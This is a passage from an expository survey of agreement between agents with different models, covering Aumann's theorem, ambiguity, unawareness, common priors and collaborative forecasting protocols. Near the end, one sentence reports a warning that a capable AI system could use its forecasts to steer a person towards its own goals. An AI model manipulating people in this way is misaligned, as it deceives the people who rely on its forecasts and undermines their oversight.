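Alice says 1/3 twice, but Bob changes his opinion only after the second time. If the true state had been 4, she would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}. Bob's answer of 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, leaving her certain of the event. Because she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out state 4.

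The first two statements surprise neither Alice nor Bob, because Alice would say 1/3 in all four states Bob considers possible, and Bob would say 1/2 in all three states Alice considers possible. But Bob's statement still makes it common knowledge that the true state is one of the first four.

The same reasoning shows why such exchanges always end. Each informative statement rules out at least one of the remaining states, and there are only finitely many states. Once Alice and Bob have each made an uninformative statement, their probabilities are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. Even then, Alice and Bob may not have shared everything they know, as the review *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates with two dice.

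Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, before that point, rational agents can take turns stating any finite sequence of opinions, unless one expresses complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. So an outsider who sees only the numbers can't conclude that either agent is irrational, or that two agents who give the same number won't change their opinions again.

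Real exchanges also require each agent to guess how much evidence the other has. Aumann imagines two people who toss a coin of unknown bias, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. If every bias is equally likely at first, someone who gets three heads in four tosses puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and someone who gets one head in four puts it at 1/3. But someone who tossed only once and got tails would also say 1/3, so each person may at first give more weight to their own tosses. They need a shared prior about the number of tosses to interpret each other's answers correctly.

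### One state space for both agents

These results assume a single set of states that Alice and Bob both understand, which agents with different ontologies lack. To learn from Bob's 1/2, Alice had to work out what he would have said in every state, so she had to know his cells as well as her own. Aumann argues that assuming this knowledge loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. But then Alice must be able to conceive of everything Bob might learn.

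The Alice who models only the heater and the temperature can't do that. If Bob tells her the probability of wilting is 0.4, her model has no event that the number could refer to. If he gives a warm greenhouse a probability of 0.8 because he has seen the plants wilt, she understands what he believes, but she can't work out what he saw.

### One message, two readings

Agents may also use the same words with different meanings. Halpern and Kets (2014) show in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* that agents with a common prior can receive the same message and end up with different beliefs.

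Here is one of their examples, adapted to the greenhouse. Last night's temperature was 10, 13 or 15 degrees, and Alice and Bob initially think these equally likely. Both then learn that the night was "mild". Alice counts 10 and 13 as mild, but calls 15 warm. Bob counts 13 and 15 as mild, but calls 10 cool. The true temperature was 13, so both use the word correctly by their own standards. Alice is now certain of the unambiguous claim that the temperature was below 14 degrees, while Bob gives it a probability of 1/2.

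Halpern and Kets prove that agents who receive the same message have the same beliefs exactly when it is common belief that everyone received it. This means that everyone is certain of it, everyone is certain that everyone is certain, and so on. Ambiguity makes this stronger condition necessary, because two agents who are each certain that both received the message may disagree about what counts as receiving it. Without ambiguity, their certainty would be enough. In one of Halpern and Kets's examples, both agents are certain that both received the message, but one of them gives probability 1/2 to a state in which the other thinks that neither did.

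Reading a note aloud to both of them may not solve the problem either. Alice and Bob would then have common knowledge of the words, but each would assume the note was true in their own sense of "mild". Alice thinks the gardener would write "mild" at 10 degrees and not at 15, while Bob thinks the opposite. They have a common prior about the temperature but not about the temperature and the wording together, so Aumann's theorem no longer applies and they can openly disagree.

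Ambiguity can't explain every disagreement. Suppose Alice knows whether the greenhouse is warm, while Bob and Carol have no information and assign probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4 to its being warm. Bob and Carol are each certain that it is warm, in their own sense of the word, exactly when Alice believes that it is warm. They therefore also assign 2/3 and 3/4 to "Alice believes that it is warm". All three mean the same thing by that statement, so Bob and Carol must have different priors.

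Agents who know that "mild" is ambiguous can remove the ambiguity by replacing the word with two terms, "mild for Alice" and "mild for Bob". Halpern and Kets (2018), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, show that a language extended in this way can describe the same situations without ambiguity. They also consider agents who never consider that others might read a word differently. Such an agent assumes its own reading is common knowledge, so it would see no need for the extra terms.

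### Agents with missing concepts

*Unawareness* means lacking a concept altogether, rather than giving it a low probability. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, 2013) model it by replacing the single set of states with several sets that differ in how much they can describe.

Suppose Alice is selling the greenhouse to Bob. She knows that there may be a lawsuit over the boundary, but has never thought about grants for solar heating. Bob knows that there may be a grant, but has never thought about lawsuits. This requires four state spaces:

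- The richest has four states, which describe both the lawsuit and the grant.
- Another has two states, which describe only the lawsuit.
- Another has two states, which describe only the grant.
- The poorest has a single state, which describes neither.

Fixed maps take each richer space to the poorer ones by dropping a detail, like the maps in the working definition of a common extension. In every state, each agent has a probability distribution over just one of the spaces, and Alice's is over the lawsuit space. The statement "there will be no lawsuit" exists only in spaces that can describe lawsuits. Bob's space can't, so he believes neither that there will be a lawsuit nor that there won't.

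The spaces also determine what Alice and Bob think about each other. In the lawsuit space, Alice can represent a Bob who has never thought about lawsuits, but she can only place his beliefs in the poorest space, because she can't represent his beliefs about grants. Bob similarly places Alice's beliefs in the poorest space.

A common prior is now a family of distributions, one for each space. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, require the distribution on each poorer space to be the marginal of the distribution on every richer space. In the greenhouse example, we assume the lawsuit and the grant are independent and each has probability 1/2.

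The greenhouse is worth 100, minus 20 if there is a lawsuit and plus 20 if there is a grant. Alice therefore expects it to be worth 90 and Bob expects 110, so at a price of 100 she strictly prefers to sell and he strictly prefers to buy. Each thinks the other values it at exactly 100 and so is indifferent but willing to trade. Their willingness to trade is a common certainty, meaning that everyone is certain of it, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. In ordinary models with a common prior, this would be possible only if both were actually indifferent. A common prior therefore no longer rules out speculative trade in every state.

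However, Heifetz and colleagues prove that there can't be common certainty that both agents *strictly* prefer to trade. In the example, Alice is certain that Bob is indifferent. If each had to pay even a small fee, each would expect the other to refuse. Meier and Schipper extend this theorem to infinite state spaces. They also mention a version by Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung in which agents are unaware of objects instead of events. In that version, trade remains impossible both when all agents are certain they have overlooked nothing and when all are certain they have overlooked something.

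If Bob agreed to pay the fee, Alice would have evidence her model can't explain. She might then suspect that he knows about something she has never considered. Meier and Schipper report that Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that agents should learn from such experiences that they may be unaware of something, and that they may become reluctant to speculate.

Heifetz and colleagues also prove a version of Aumann's theorem in which agents with different levels of awareness still can't agree to disagree if they have a common prior. This is plausible because, as we trace what Alice thinks that Bob thinks that she thinks, and so on, each step either stays in the same space or moves to a less expressive one. In their proof of the trading theorem, Meier and Schipper find a minimal space in which the common certainty holds, so this descent can't continue forever.

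The surviving theorem covers only events that both agents can describe. Alice and Bob can't have common certainty that they disagree about the temperature, but the theorem doesn't apply to wilting until Alice acquires that concept.

### Must everyone know the common prior?

Even with a shared vocabulary, having the same prior isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also requires the agents to have common knowledge of what their prior is.

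One of his examples has six states, and the event is {2, 4, 6}. Alice's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and her prior makes all six states equally likely, so her probability for the event is 1/2 in every state. Bob's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. In states 1 to 3 he has the same prior as Alice, which gives the event a probability of 1/3. In states 4 to 6 he has a different prior, with probability 4/9 for state 5 and 1/9 for each of the other five states. His probability for the event is (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9), which is again 1/3.

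Alice and Bob have the same prior, and if the true state is 1, both update correctly. Her probability is 1/2 and his is 1/3 in every state, so both numbers are common knowledge. They can repeat the numbers to each other forever without learning anything.

If Bob had the uniform prior in every state, he would have said 2/3 in states 4 to 6, so Alice could have inferred from his 1/3 that the state was 1, 2 or 3. She would then have said 1/2, and Bob could have ruled out state 3 and moved to 1/2 too. In Lederman's example, Alice learns nothing from Bob's answer, because he could have reached the same number from a different prior.

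Lederman also constructs a case in which the agents have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is. They assign an event probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, and both probabilities are again common knowledge. No finite level of mutual knowledge about the prior is enough to prevent such disagreement. He finds similar cases when the agents don't have common knowledge that they update by Bayes' rule, that they learn only truths, or that anyone who knows something knows that they know it.

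Lederman wants to defend the idea that equally rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Open disagreement between scientists with similar training need not mean that they have different priors or that someone is irrational. He admits that his finite examples feel artificial, and they don't establish how often real disagreements arise in this way. Common knowledge of the prior seems especially unlikely between agents with different ontologies, since each would have to know the other's probabilities for things it may not be able to describe.

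### Priors that are almost the same

A less demanding approach is to ask how much agents can disagree when their priors are close. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman starts from the agents' present beliefs and considers every prior that could have produced them. If a single prior could have produced both Alice's and Bob's beliefs, they count as having a common prior for Aumann's theorem, even if they actually started from different priors.

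In an example with eight states, Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Alice's prior gave 1/9 to each of the first six states and 1/6 to each of the last two. Bob's gave 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the others. But each agent considers the states within any one of their own cells equally likely. Both would therefore have reached the beliefs they now hold if they had started from a shared uniform prior, so they can't have common knowledge of a disagreement.

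When no single prior fits both agents, Hellman takes the two closest priors, one for each agent. The agents' *prior distance* δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two priors, which is also the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is common knowledge that Alice gives an event probability a and Bob gives it probability b, Aumann's averaging argument shows that all of Alice's possible priors give it a and all of Bob's give it b, so a and b differ by at most δ.

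The same distance limits betting. If δ = 10⁻⁹ and it is common knowledge that both agents expect to gain more than a dollar from a bet, then more than a billion dollars must be at stake in some state. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, extend this link between priors and bets to infinite state spaces.

A small difference in original priors can still lead to a large disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a probability of 0.999 to the greenhouse equipment working. Alice gives 0.0009 to a broken heater and 0.0001 to a broken vent, and Bob gives the reverse. Their priors are almost identical, but if they learn together that something has broken, she gives a broken heater a probability of 0.9 and he gives it 0.1. Hellman's distance must therefore be measured over the states that remain possible given their common knowledge, where it is 0.8 in this example.

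Further information can only reduce the prior distance. If both agents give positive probability to every state they can't rule out, the distance reaches zero after a limited number of steps, each of which splits at least one cell. For two agents, the number of steps is at most the number of states minus the number of initial cells, plus one. The broken-equipment example has two states and two cells, so one step is enough. Once Alice finds out which part is broken, Bob's prior would also account for her beliefs. He may still think the heater is fine when she knows it isn't, but their disagreement is no longer common knowledge.

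### Extending beliefs to a new concept

Suppose Bob finally teaches Alice a concept she lacked. Bayes' rule can't determine her new beliefs, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the ratio of the probabilities of any two old events stays the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

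For example, suppose Alice thinks that a poor crop is due either to cold, with probability 0.6, or to drought, with probability 0.4. Bob tells her about blight. If she now gives blight a probability of 0.2, cold gets 0.48 and drought 0.32. If she later rules out blight, ordinary updating returns her to 0.6 and 0.4, which is how the rule got its name. If a new concept only divides an old possibility, such as cold into frost and cold winds, the probabilities of the parts must add up to the old probability. Her new model is then an extension of her old one under the working definition.

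The rule doesn't determine how much probability blight should get, so two agents who start with the same prior, learn the same concept and follow the rule can end up with different priors.

Philosophers have also found cases in which the rule itself seems wrong. In one, based on an example by Anna Mahtani, Alice finds that someone has watered the plants in a greenhouse. She thinks that only the owner and one tenant, Bob, use the greenhouse, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Then she realizes there may be a second tenant. If she keeps the owner and Bob equally likely, she might give them 0.4 each and the second tenant 0.2. But "a tenant did it" used to be as likely as "the owner did it", and now their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Alice can't preserve both ratios, because "Bob did it" and "a tenant did it" covered the same states in her old model and cover different ones in her new model.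 Before she can apply the rule, she has to match her new vocabulary to her old one by deciding which new event corresponds to the old one.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that a new concept can change the relative probabilities of old events. Suppose Alice starts with a probability of 0.1 that her thermometer is faulty, then sees it read 30 degrees on a cold night with the heater off. She thinks a faulty thermometer would show this with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.01, so a fault is now ten times as likely as no fault. Bob then tells her that compost can give off heat, which she had never considered. If this raises the probability of the reading from a sound thermometer to 0.1, the two possibilities should now be equally likely, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at ten to one.

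It seems reasonable for Alice to keep her old ratios when a new concept has no bearing on them. When the concept offers a new explanation for something she has already seen, she should instead return to her original prior, extend it, and update again on all her evidence. She can do this only if she has kept a record of what she saw, not just the probabilities she arrived at.

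## Can agents combine their knowledge by exchanging only predictions?

Alice and Bob can exchange predictions until they agree and still miss something they could have worked out together. Suppose each tosses a fair coin in private, and they want to predict whether exactly one of the two coins landed heads. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the outcome is the *parity* of the two bits, which is their sum modulo 2. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict the parity, so Alice and Bob both predict 1/2. They agree immediately, and repeating their predictions teaches them nothing. If either had revealed how their own coin landed, the other would have known the outcome for certain.

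*Information aggregation* means reaching the belief the agents would hold if they had pooled all their evidence. In the parity example, the agents agree without aggregating their information. Sometimes agents can't pool their evidence, perhaps because the law forbids it or because one agent can't interpret the other's evidence. A doctor, for example, can't easily describe a patient's reaction to touch in a form that a computer model can use. In such cases, it would help if agents could aggregate their information by exchanging only forecasts.

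### When agreement is enough

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that agreement does aggregate information when the agents' evidence has diminishing returns. In the earlier example of the drawer with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, Alice and Bob each see one toss. A forecast's squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the coin is two-headed, 0 if not). Before any toss, the expected squared error is 0.25. One toss reduces it to 0.167, and a second reduces it to 0.100. Bob's toss therefore reduces the expected error by 0.083 for someone who has seen nothing, but by only 0.067 for someone who has seen Alice's toss.

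Pieces of evidence like these are *substitutes*. The two coins in the parity example are *complements*, because the first one learned is worth nothing and the second is worth the full 0.25. Exchanging forecasts works well in the drawer example because Alice's forecast reveals which side she saw, which lets Bob take both tosses into account.

Evidence can look like substitutes at the start and still contain a parity problem. Suppose the size of the crop depends mostly on the season, which Alice and Bob both know, and slightly on the parity of their private coins. Alice's evidence would improve a stranger's forecast a lot because it includes the season, but it would improve Bob's only slightly, by letting him work out the parity. Since neither coin alone reveals the parity, Alice and Bob immediately agree on a forecast that ignores the coins.

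Frongillo and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold at every stage of a conversation, and call this *rectangle substitutes*. Suppose the messages so far have narrowed Alice's possible evidence to a set S and Bob's to a set T. Let a and b be their actual evidence, and let err(·, ·) be the expected squared error of the best forecast given what someone knows about each. Then for every S and T,

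err(S, b) − err(a, b) ≤ err(S, T) − err(a, T).

The left side measures how much Alice's exact evidence would help someone who already has Bob's, and the right side measures how much it would help an outsider who has only followed the conversation.

Under this condition, if Alice's and Bob's forecasts p_A and p_B satisfy ¼E[(p_A − p_B)²] ≤ ε, the mean squared distance of each from the pooled forecast is at most 10ε^(1/3). We can see why by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the forecasts are nearly always close, they nearly always fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's is in. An outsider who knew only that interval would change their forecast little after learning the rest of Alice's evidence. By the substitutes condition, that evidence would improve Bob's forecast no more than the outsider's, so Bob's forecast must already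 be close to the pooled forecast.

The bound is loose. To guarantee a mean squared distance of 0.01, ε has to be one billionth, which means the forecasts typically differ by about 0.00006.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives a shorter proof for evidence that is independent given the outcome, as the two tosses are once we know which coin it is. Together, several such pieces of evidence reveal at most as many bits about the outcome as the sum of what they reveal separately. So if each of n agents knows at most ε bits about the outcome beyond what the conversation has made public, at most nε bits remain unshared.

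Both results are about perfect Bayesians with a common and correct prior. Such agents can work out what each other's forecasts reveal, but agents with different ontologies usually can't.

### Agreement without a prior

Bob could learn from experience how to treat Alice's forecasts. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers two agents who forecast together every day. Each morning, Alice and Bob take turns stating a probability that the plants will wilt, until their probabilities are close enough. In the evening, both see whether the plants wilted.

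Alice is *conversation-calibrated* if her forecasts are right on average given what she just said and what Bob said just before. For every round k and every pair of numbers u and v,

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0,

where yₜ is 1 if the plants wilted on day t and 0 if they didn't, and the sum covers the days on which Bob said u in round k − 1 and Alice said v in round k. For example, on the days when Bob said 0.3 and Alice answered 0.4, the plants must have wilted 40% of the time. A perfect Bayesian with the right prior would be correct on average given the whole conversation. Calibration given only the last two numbers is much easier to achieve, and simple algorithms can achieve it approximately whatever the weather does.

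If both agents are conversation-calibrated, each disagreement improves their forecasts. On the days in the example, Bob's 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.25 and Alice's 0.4 has 0.24. The improvement is always the square of the gap between the forecasts, here 0.1² = 0.01. If they differ by at least ε on a fraction δ of days, the average error falls by at least δε² in that round. The error can't fall below zero, so within 1/(ε²δ) rounds Alice and Bob reach *(ε, δ)-agreement*, meaning that their forecasts differ by at most ε except on a fraction δ of days. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, this takes at most 1,000 rounds.

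Agents can also exchange recommended actions, such as "open the vents", instead of probabilities. They then need at most 1/(εδ) rounds before each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own. The method extends to more than two agents, and it works with any existing forecasting model once someone adds the calibration algorithm.

However, calibration doesn't solve the parity problem. Two agents who always say 1/2 about a fair coin's parity are perfectly calibrated.

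### One day of collaborative prediction

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add a stronger condition under which the forecasts become as accurate as those of a model trained on both agents' data. Each day of their protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob each look at their own readings, which they never show each other.
2. Alice states a forecast.
3. Bob replies with a forecast based on his readings, her number and their past record.
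4. They continue in turn for K rounds, even if they agree earlier.
5. The last number is their joint forecast.
6. They find out what happened, and both update their learning programs.

Suppose the greenhouse has two heaters, each on half the time independently of the other, and the plants wilt exactly when the second is on. Alice can see only the first heater. Bob has a meter that shows how many heaters are on. Alice first gives wilting a probability of 1/2, because the first heater's state doesn't help her predict the second's. Bob says 0 if the meter shows none and 1 if it shows two. If it shows one, he says 1/2, and Alice can infer that exactly one heater is on. If hers is off, the second must be on, so she says 1. If hers is on, she says 0.

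Alice can learn this without knowing that Bob has a meter. She keeps a separate learning program for each round and each range of values of Bob's last forecast. The program for "round 3, Bob said about 1/2" trains only on the days when that happened, and it soon learns that on those days the plants wilt exactly when her heater is off.

No formula for combining Alice's and Bob's first forecasts can achieve this, because Alice's first forecast is always 1/2, whatever she knows about her heater. Collina and colleagues use a similar example to prove that interaction is necessary, even when the best forecast from each agent's readings, and from all the readings together, is a linear function of those readings.

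### From separate rules to a joint one

Let H_A be the set of rules Alice can learn from her readings, such as linear functions of them, and let H_B be the same for Bob. H_J is a set of rules that use both agents' readings. Alice has no *conversation swap regret* if, for every round k and every u and v,

Σ (v − yₜ)² ≤ min Σ (h(xₜ) − yₜ)².

Here xₜ stands for Alice's readings on day t, and the minimum is over all rules h in H_A. As before, both sums cover the days on which Bob said u and Alice then said v. The condition means that no rule Alice could have learned would have beaten her forecast on those days. If H_A includes the constant rules, the condition implies that she is conversation-calibrated. Real learning programs satisfy the condition only approximately, but their average shortfall shrinks over time.

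The other requirement is the *weak-learning condition*, which connects the three sets of rules. It requires an increasing function w, positive for positive γ, that satisfies the following for every distribution over days. If the best rule in H_J has an expected squared error at least γ lower than the best constant forecast, then some rule in H_A or H_B has an error at least w(γ) lower than that forecast. So if Alice and Bob can beat the best constant forecast with their combined readings, at least one of them must be able to beat it alone. The parity example violates this condition if H_J includes the parity rule, because that rule reduces the error by 0.25 and neither agent can reduce it alone.

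Linear functions satisfy the condition. A linear function of both agents' readings is the sum of one part that depends on Alice's and one that depends on Bob's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one part must be too. After suitable rescaling, that part improves on the best constant by at least

w(γ) = γ²/(16C²),

where C is the largest value that either part can take. With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.2 guarantees an individual improvement of only 0.0025. Collina and colleagues prove that the square is unavoidable, because one agent's readings may consist almost entirely of noise that the other's would cancel.

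They then combine the two requirements in what they call a boosting theorem, after the machine-learning technique of building a strong predictor from weak ones. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob has a rule that would improve a series of forecasts, even on only those days that received the same forecast. Then no joint rule can improve the forecasts either. A joint rule that did better would have to do better on at least one group of days with the same forecast, say 0.4. The forecast is constant within that group, so the joint rule would beat a constant there. By the weak-learning condition, some rule of Alice's or Bob's would beat that constant too, which contradicts the assumption that neither has such a rule.

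It remains to find one series of forecasts that neither agent can improve. Alice's forecasts pass the test for her rules and Bob's pass it for his, so a round in which the two nearly coincide is enough. Collina and colleagues show that in at least one round, the fraction of days on which the forecast differs by ε or more from the previous round's is at most 1/(2Kε²), plus a learning error. With ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the first term is 5%. The agents may reach agreement in different rounds on different days, and a series assembled from different rounds might fail the test, so the conversation always runs for K rounds. The round in which the forecasts nearly coincide may not be the last, but the average error can't rise much afterwards, so the final forecasts are nearly as good.

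### How strong is the guarantee?

For linear rules, the joint forecasts eventually do as well as the best linear function of all the readings, though this may take a very long time. If K grows as T^(3/28), where T is the number of days, the total excess error is at most about T^(55/56), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average daily excess therefore shrinks as T^(−1/56), and halving it takes 2⁵⁶ times as many days, or about 72 quadrillion. This worst-case bound applies even if an adversary chooses the weather, and Collina and colleagues expect better bounds under milder assumptions. They also describe a simpler version for data from a fixed distribution, in which the agents train on past cases and then hold a conversation about each new one.

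The theorem also leads to a new result about perfect Bayesians, who have no conversation swap regret on average because their forecasts already make the best use of their readings. *Whatever their common prior, two Bayesians who exchange forecasts end up about as accurate as the best bounded linear function of their joint evidence, or more accurate.* After K rounds, their expected squared error exceeds that function's by at most a constant times C·K^(−1/6), so halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

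Unlike Frongillo and colleagues' theorem, this one assumes nothing about how the agents' evidence is related. In the heater example, Alice's heater is worth nothing alone and 0.125 once we know Bob's meter reading, so the two pieces of evidence aren't substitutes, yet the conversation recovers everything. In exchange, the theorem uses a less ambitious benchmark. In the parity example, the best linear function of the two coins is the constant 1/2, so Alice and Bob match the benchmark without learning anything.

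The weak-learning condition can't be relaxed for this approach. Whenever it fails, there are cases in which neither agent can improve on a constant forecast but a joint rule can. Both agents can then keep forecasting that constant with no swap regret. Collina and colleagues also show that the forecasts have to match each agent's best rule separately for each value of the forecast, not just over all days together.

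### Other ways to communicate

In the parity example, Alice could have told Bob how her coin landed. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) allow any short messages, not just forecasts. They prove that if some short exchange leads to good decisions, a fast algorithm can find one that is nearly as good and whose length doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. Assuming that a good short exchange exists is weaker than assuming the weak-learning condition, which implies it.

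They also construct cases in which agents immediately agree on which action is best, but that action is a poor one. If finding the best decisions would take ten bits of communication, for instance, the action they agree on may score as little as 1/32 out of a maximum of 1. But their method requires the joint distribution of Alice's and Bob's observations, and two agents who knew this distribution would already have much of the common model they are looking for.

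*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) avoids long conversations by having each agent train once and pass its predictions to others in a network, who can use them as inputs. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) points out that the errors of a linear model fitted by least squares are uncorrelated with every input, including the predictions received from other agents. The order of the agents can matter. In the heater example, if Bob goes first and passes on his forecast, Alice can double it and subtract her own reading to get the right answer every time. If Alice goes first, she passes on a constant 1/2, which doesn't improve Bob's forecast.

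Collina and colleagues leave experiments with their protocol to future work. Experiments on language models that exchange messages give a rough idea of what could go wrong in practice. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) scores such agents separately on whether they agree and whether they are right. When the agents explained their answers on a task that required pooling information, the share of runs in which they were both right and in agreement rose from 37% after two rounds to 92% after ten. On a task that required reconciling facts, that share rose only from 31% to 38%, and in another 30% of runs the agents were accurate but disagreed.

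More conversation sometimes reduced accuracy. Of the 193 reconciliation runs that were accurate at some point, 37 later lost accuracy at least once, though some recovered. Calibrated forecasters would rarely have this problem, since their average error can't rise much from one round to the next. These agents exchanged explanations and had no such guarantee, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

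### A shared forecast without a shared model

Alice and Bob can use collaborative prediction with almost no common vocabulary. They only need to agree on what counts as wilting and observe it every evening. They don't have to match their terms, translate their latents or know what the other one measures. This is a big advantage over the methods in earlier sections for a person working with a computer model whose inputs make no sense to them.

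But the result is a series of forecasts of one outcome. Alice still doesn't know that there is a second heater, and neither agent has a model that covers both her heater and Bob's meter. If Bob leaves, the forecasts lose his contribution. If someone asks about the price of tomatoes, the agents have to build up a new record of outcomes. They also can't answer questions about something that neither of them observes directly, such as a plant's underlying health.

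Planning is a further problem because, as in the earlier example of the vents, the record covers only what the gardener did, not what would happen if she did something else. Collina and colleagues also assume that both agents are honest, and warn that a capable AI system could use its forecasts to steer a person towards its own goals.

Alice and Bob could hold a separate conversation for every event they care about, but the resulting probabilities might be inconsistent. One conversation could end with a probability of 0.3 that the plants will wilt tomorrow, and another with 0.4 that they will wilt *and* the greenhouse will be warm. Each series of forecasts could be well calibrated over the year, but no single model can assign both of these probabilities.

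## How much communication and computation does agreement take?

The proof that Alice and Bob must eventually agree doesn't put a useful limit on how long it takes. Each informative statement rules out at least one state, but a greenhouse described by 50 yes/no variables has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. The total time depends on how many messages they exchange and how much computation each one takes. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves that honest, rational people need surprisingly few messages to agree, contrary to his initial suspicion that they disagree because agreeing would take too long. Computing those messages may still be difficult.

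### Counting messages

Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior and want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of plants that will wilt. They take turns stating their current expectation. Aaronson proves that they reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however many states there are. Here δ is a probability under their shared prior.

The proof tracks the square of the speaker's expectation, averaged over all states. After Alice speaks, Bob's new expectation is based on both her number and his own evidence. Across all states where she would have said the same thing, his expectations average to hers, so the average square of his expectation exceeds that of hers by exactly the mean squared gap between them. If the two expectations differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this average rises by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1,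 so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

In the earlier example with nine states, the average square is 2/27 when Alice first speaks, 3/27 when Bob replies and 4/27 when Alice speaks again. Bob then agrees with her, and the average stays at 4/27.

If Alice and Bob want their estimates to be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages, whether there are ten possible states or 2⁵⁰. If they want to be within 0.01 with probability 0.99, the limit rises to a million. The earlier bound for calibrated agents without a prior has the same form.

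An expectation is a real number, so Alice could hide a lot of information in its digits. Aaronson rules this out with an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out what Charlie expects. Each then says "high" if their own expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. These messages take two bits each, and the number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, so the limit of 64 becomes about 200,000, but Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

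### Why so few messages are enough

Agreement takes little communication partly because Alice and Bob only have to agree with each other. If they each hold a string of n bits, and a random function of both strings determines the answer, they need to exchange about n bits to estimate that answer to within 0.1. They can agree much sooner, as they did about the parity of two coins, because their estimates are close when neither has learned anything useful.

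The guarantee also depends on the prior being right. If the prior makes the true state extremely unlikely, Alice and Bob may need far more messages, and Aaronson conjectures that in some cases no protocol can avoid this. The theorem guarantees only that both of them *expect* to agree soon, unlike people in most arguments. Suppose Bob gives something a probability of 5% and Alice replies with 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

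For the turn-taking protocol, the upper bound is nearly the best possible. Aaronson constructs a case in which Alice and Bob hold lists of random bits, and each bit matters only in combination with the other person's neighbouring bits. When Alice reveals a bit, she resolves the current disagreement but creates a new one of the same size, and they go on like this for nearly 1/ε² messages. In the same case, a different protocol needs only two messages, each with a fixed number of bits. In that protocol, Alice and Bob add more and more noise to successive bits, so that the information fades out gradually. For protocols in general, Aaronson could only prove that some cases require about log(1/ε) bits, which leaves a large gap between the lower and upper bounds.

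### The work behind each message

A perfect Bayesian may have to average over an enormous number of states to compute even her first message. Aaronson therefore considers agents with limited computing power who can evaluate the quantity in any given state and draw a random state that fits a given set of evidence, whether Alice's or Bob's.

Aaronson requires such agents to imitate perfect Bayesians so closely that a referee who knows the true state and reads the whole conversation can barely tell the difference. Without this requirement, the agents could easily agree by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3.

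Sampling only approximates an expectation, and a tiny error could turn a "medium" message into a "high" one. The agents avoid this by adding a little random noise to each message. Perfect Bayesians following the same protocol would also add this noise, and would still agree within 2/(δε²) messages.

Alice prepares for the conversation by building a tree of samples:

1. She draws K states that fit her own evidence.
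2. For each of these, she draws K states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true state.
3. For each of those, she draws K states that she would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message.

When Bob speaks, Alice gives more weight to the branches in which he would probably have said the same thing. She can then estimate her new expectation from the weighted tree.

The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Halving ε therefore multiplies the exponent by at least 64. Even when ε and δ are both 1/2, the bound is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ samples and evaluations, a number with about 11,000 digits.

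Aaronson admits that this is impractical but expects that others can improve it. Most of the computation is needed because Alice can't directly sample states that fit both her evidence and the conversation so far, so she has to draw a huge number of states and discount nearly all of them. People who have had other conversations can presumably do better. But sampling correctly from an agent's beliefs may be hard, and Collina and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for protocols that don't require it.

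### Dropping the common prior

Aaronson concludes that the common prior is a bigger obstacle to applying Aumann's theorem than communication or computation. Aran Nayebi analysed agreement without a common prior in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The bounds below are from the revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

Nayebi treats AI alignment as agreement among N agents, both people and AI systems, on M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that scores each state from 0 to 1. For every task, any two agents' expected scores must differ by at most ε, and the total probability of failure must be at most δ.

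The agents begin by exchanging expectations until a single prior could have produced all their current beliefs, which is Hellman's condition for a common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's protocol. Nayebi's bound on the total number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

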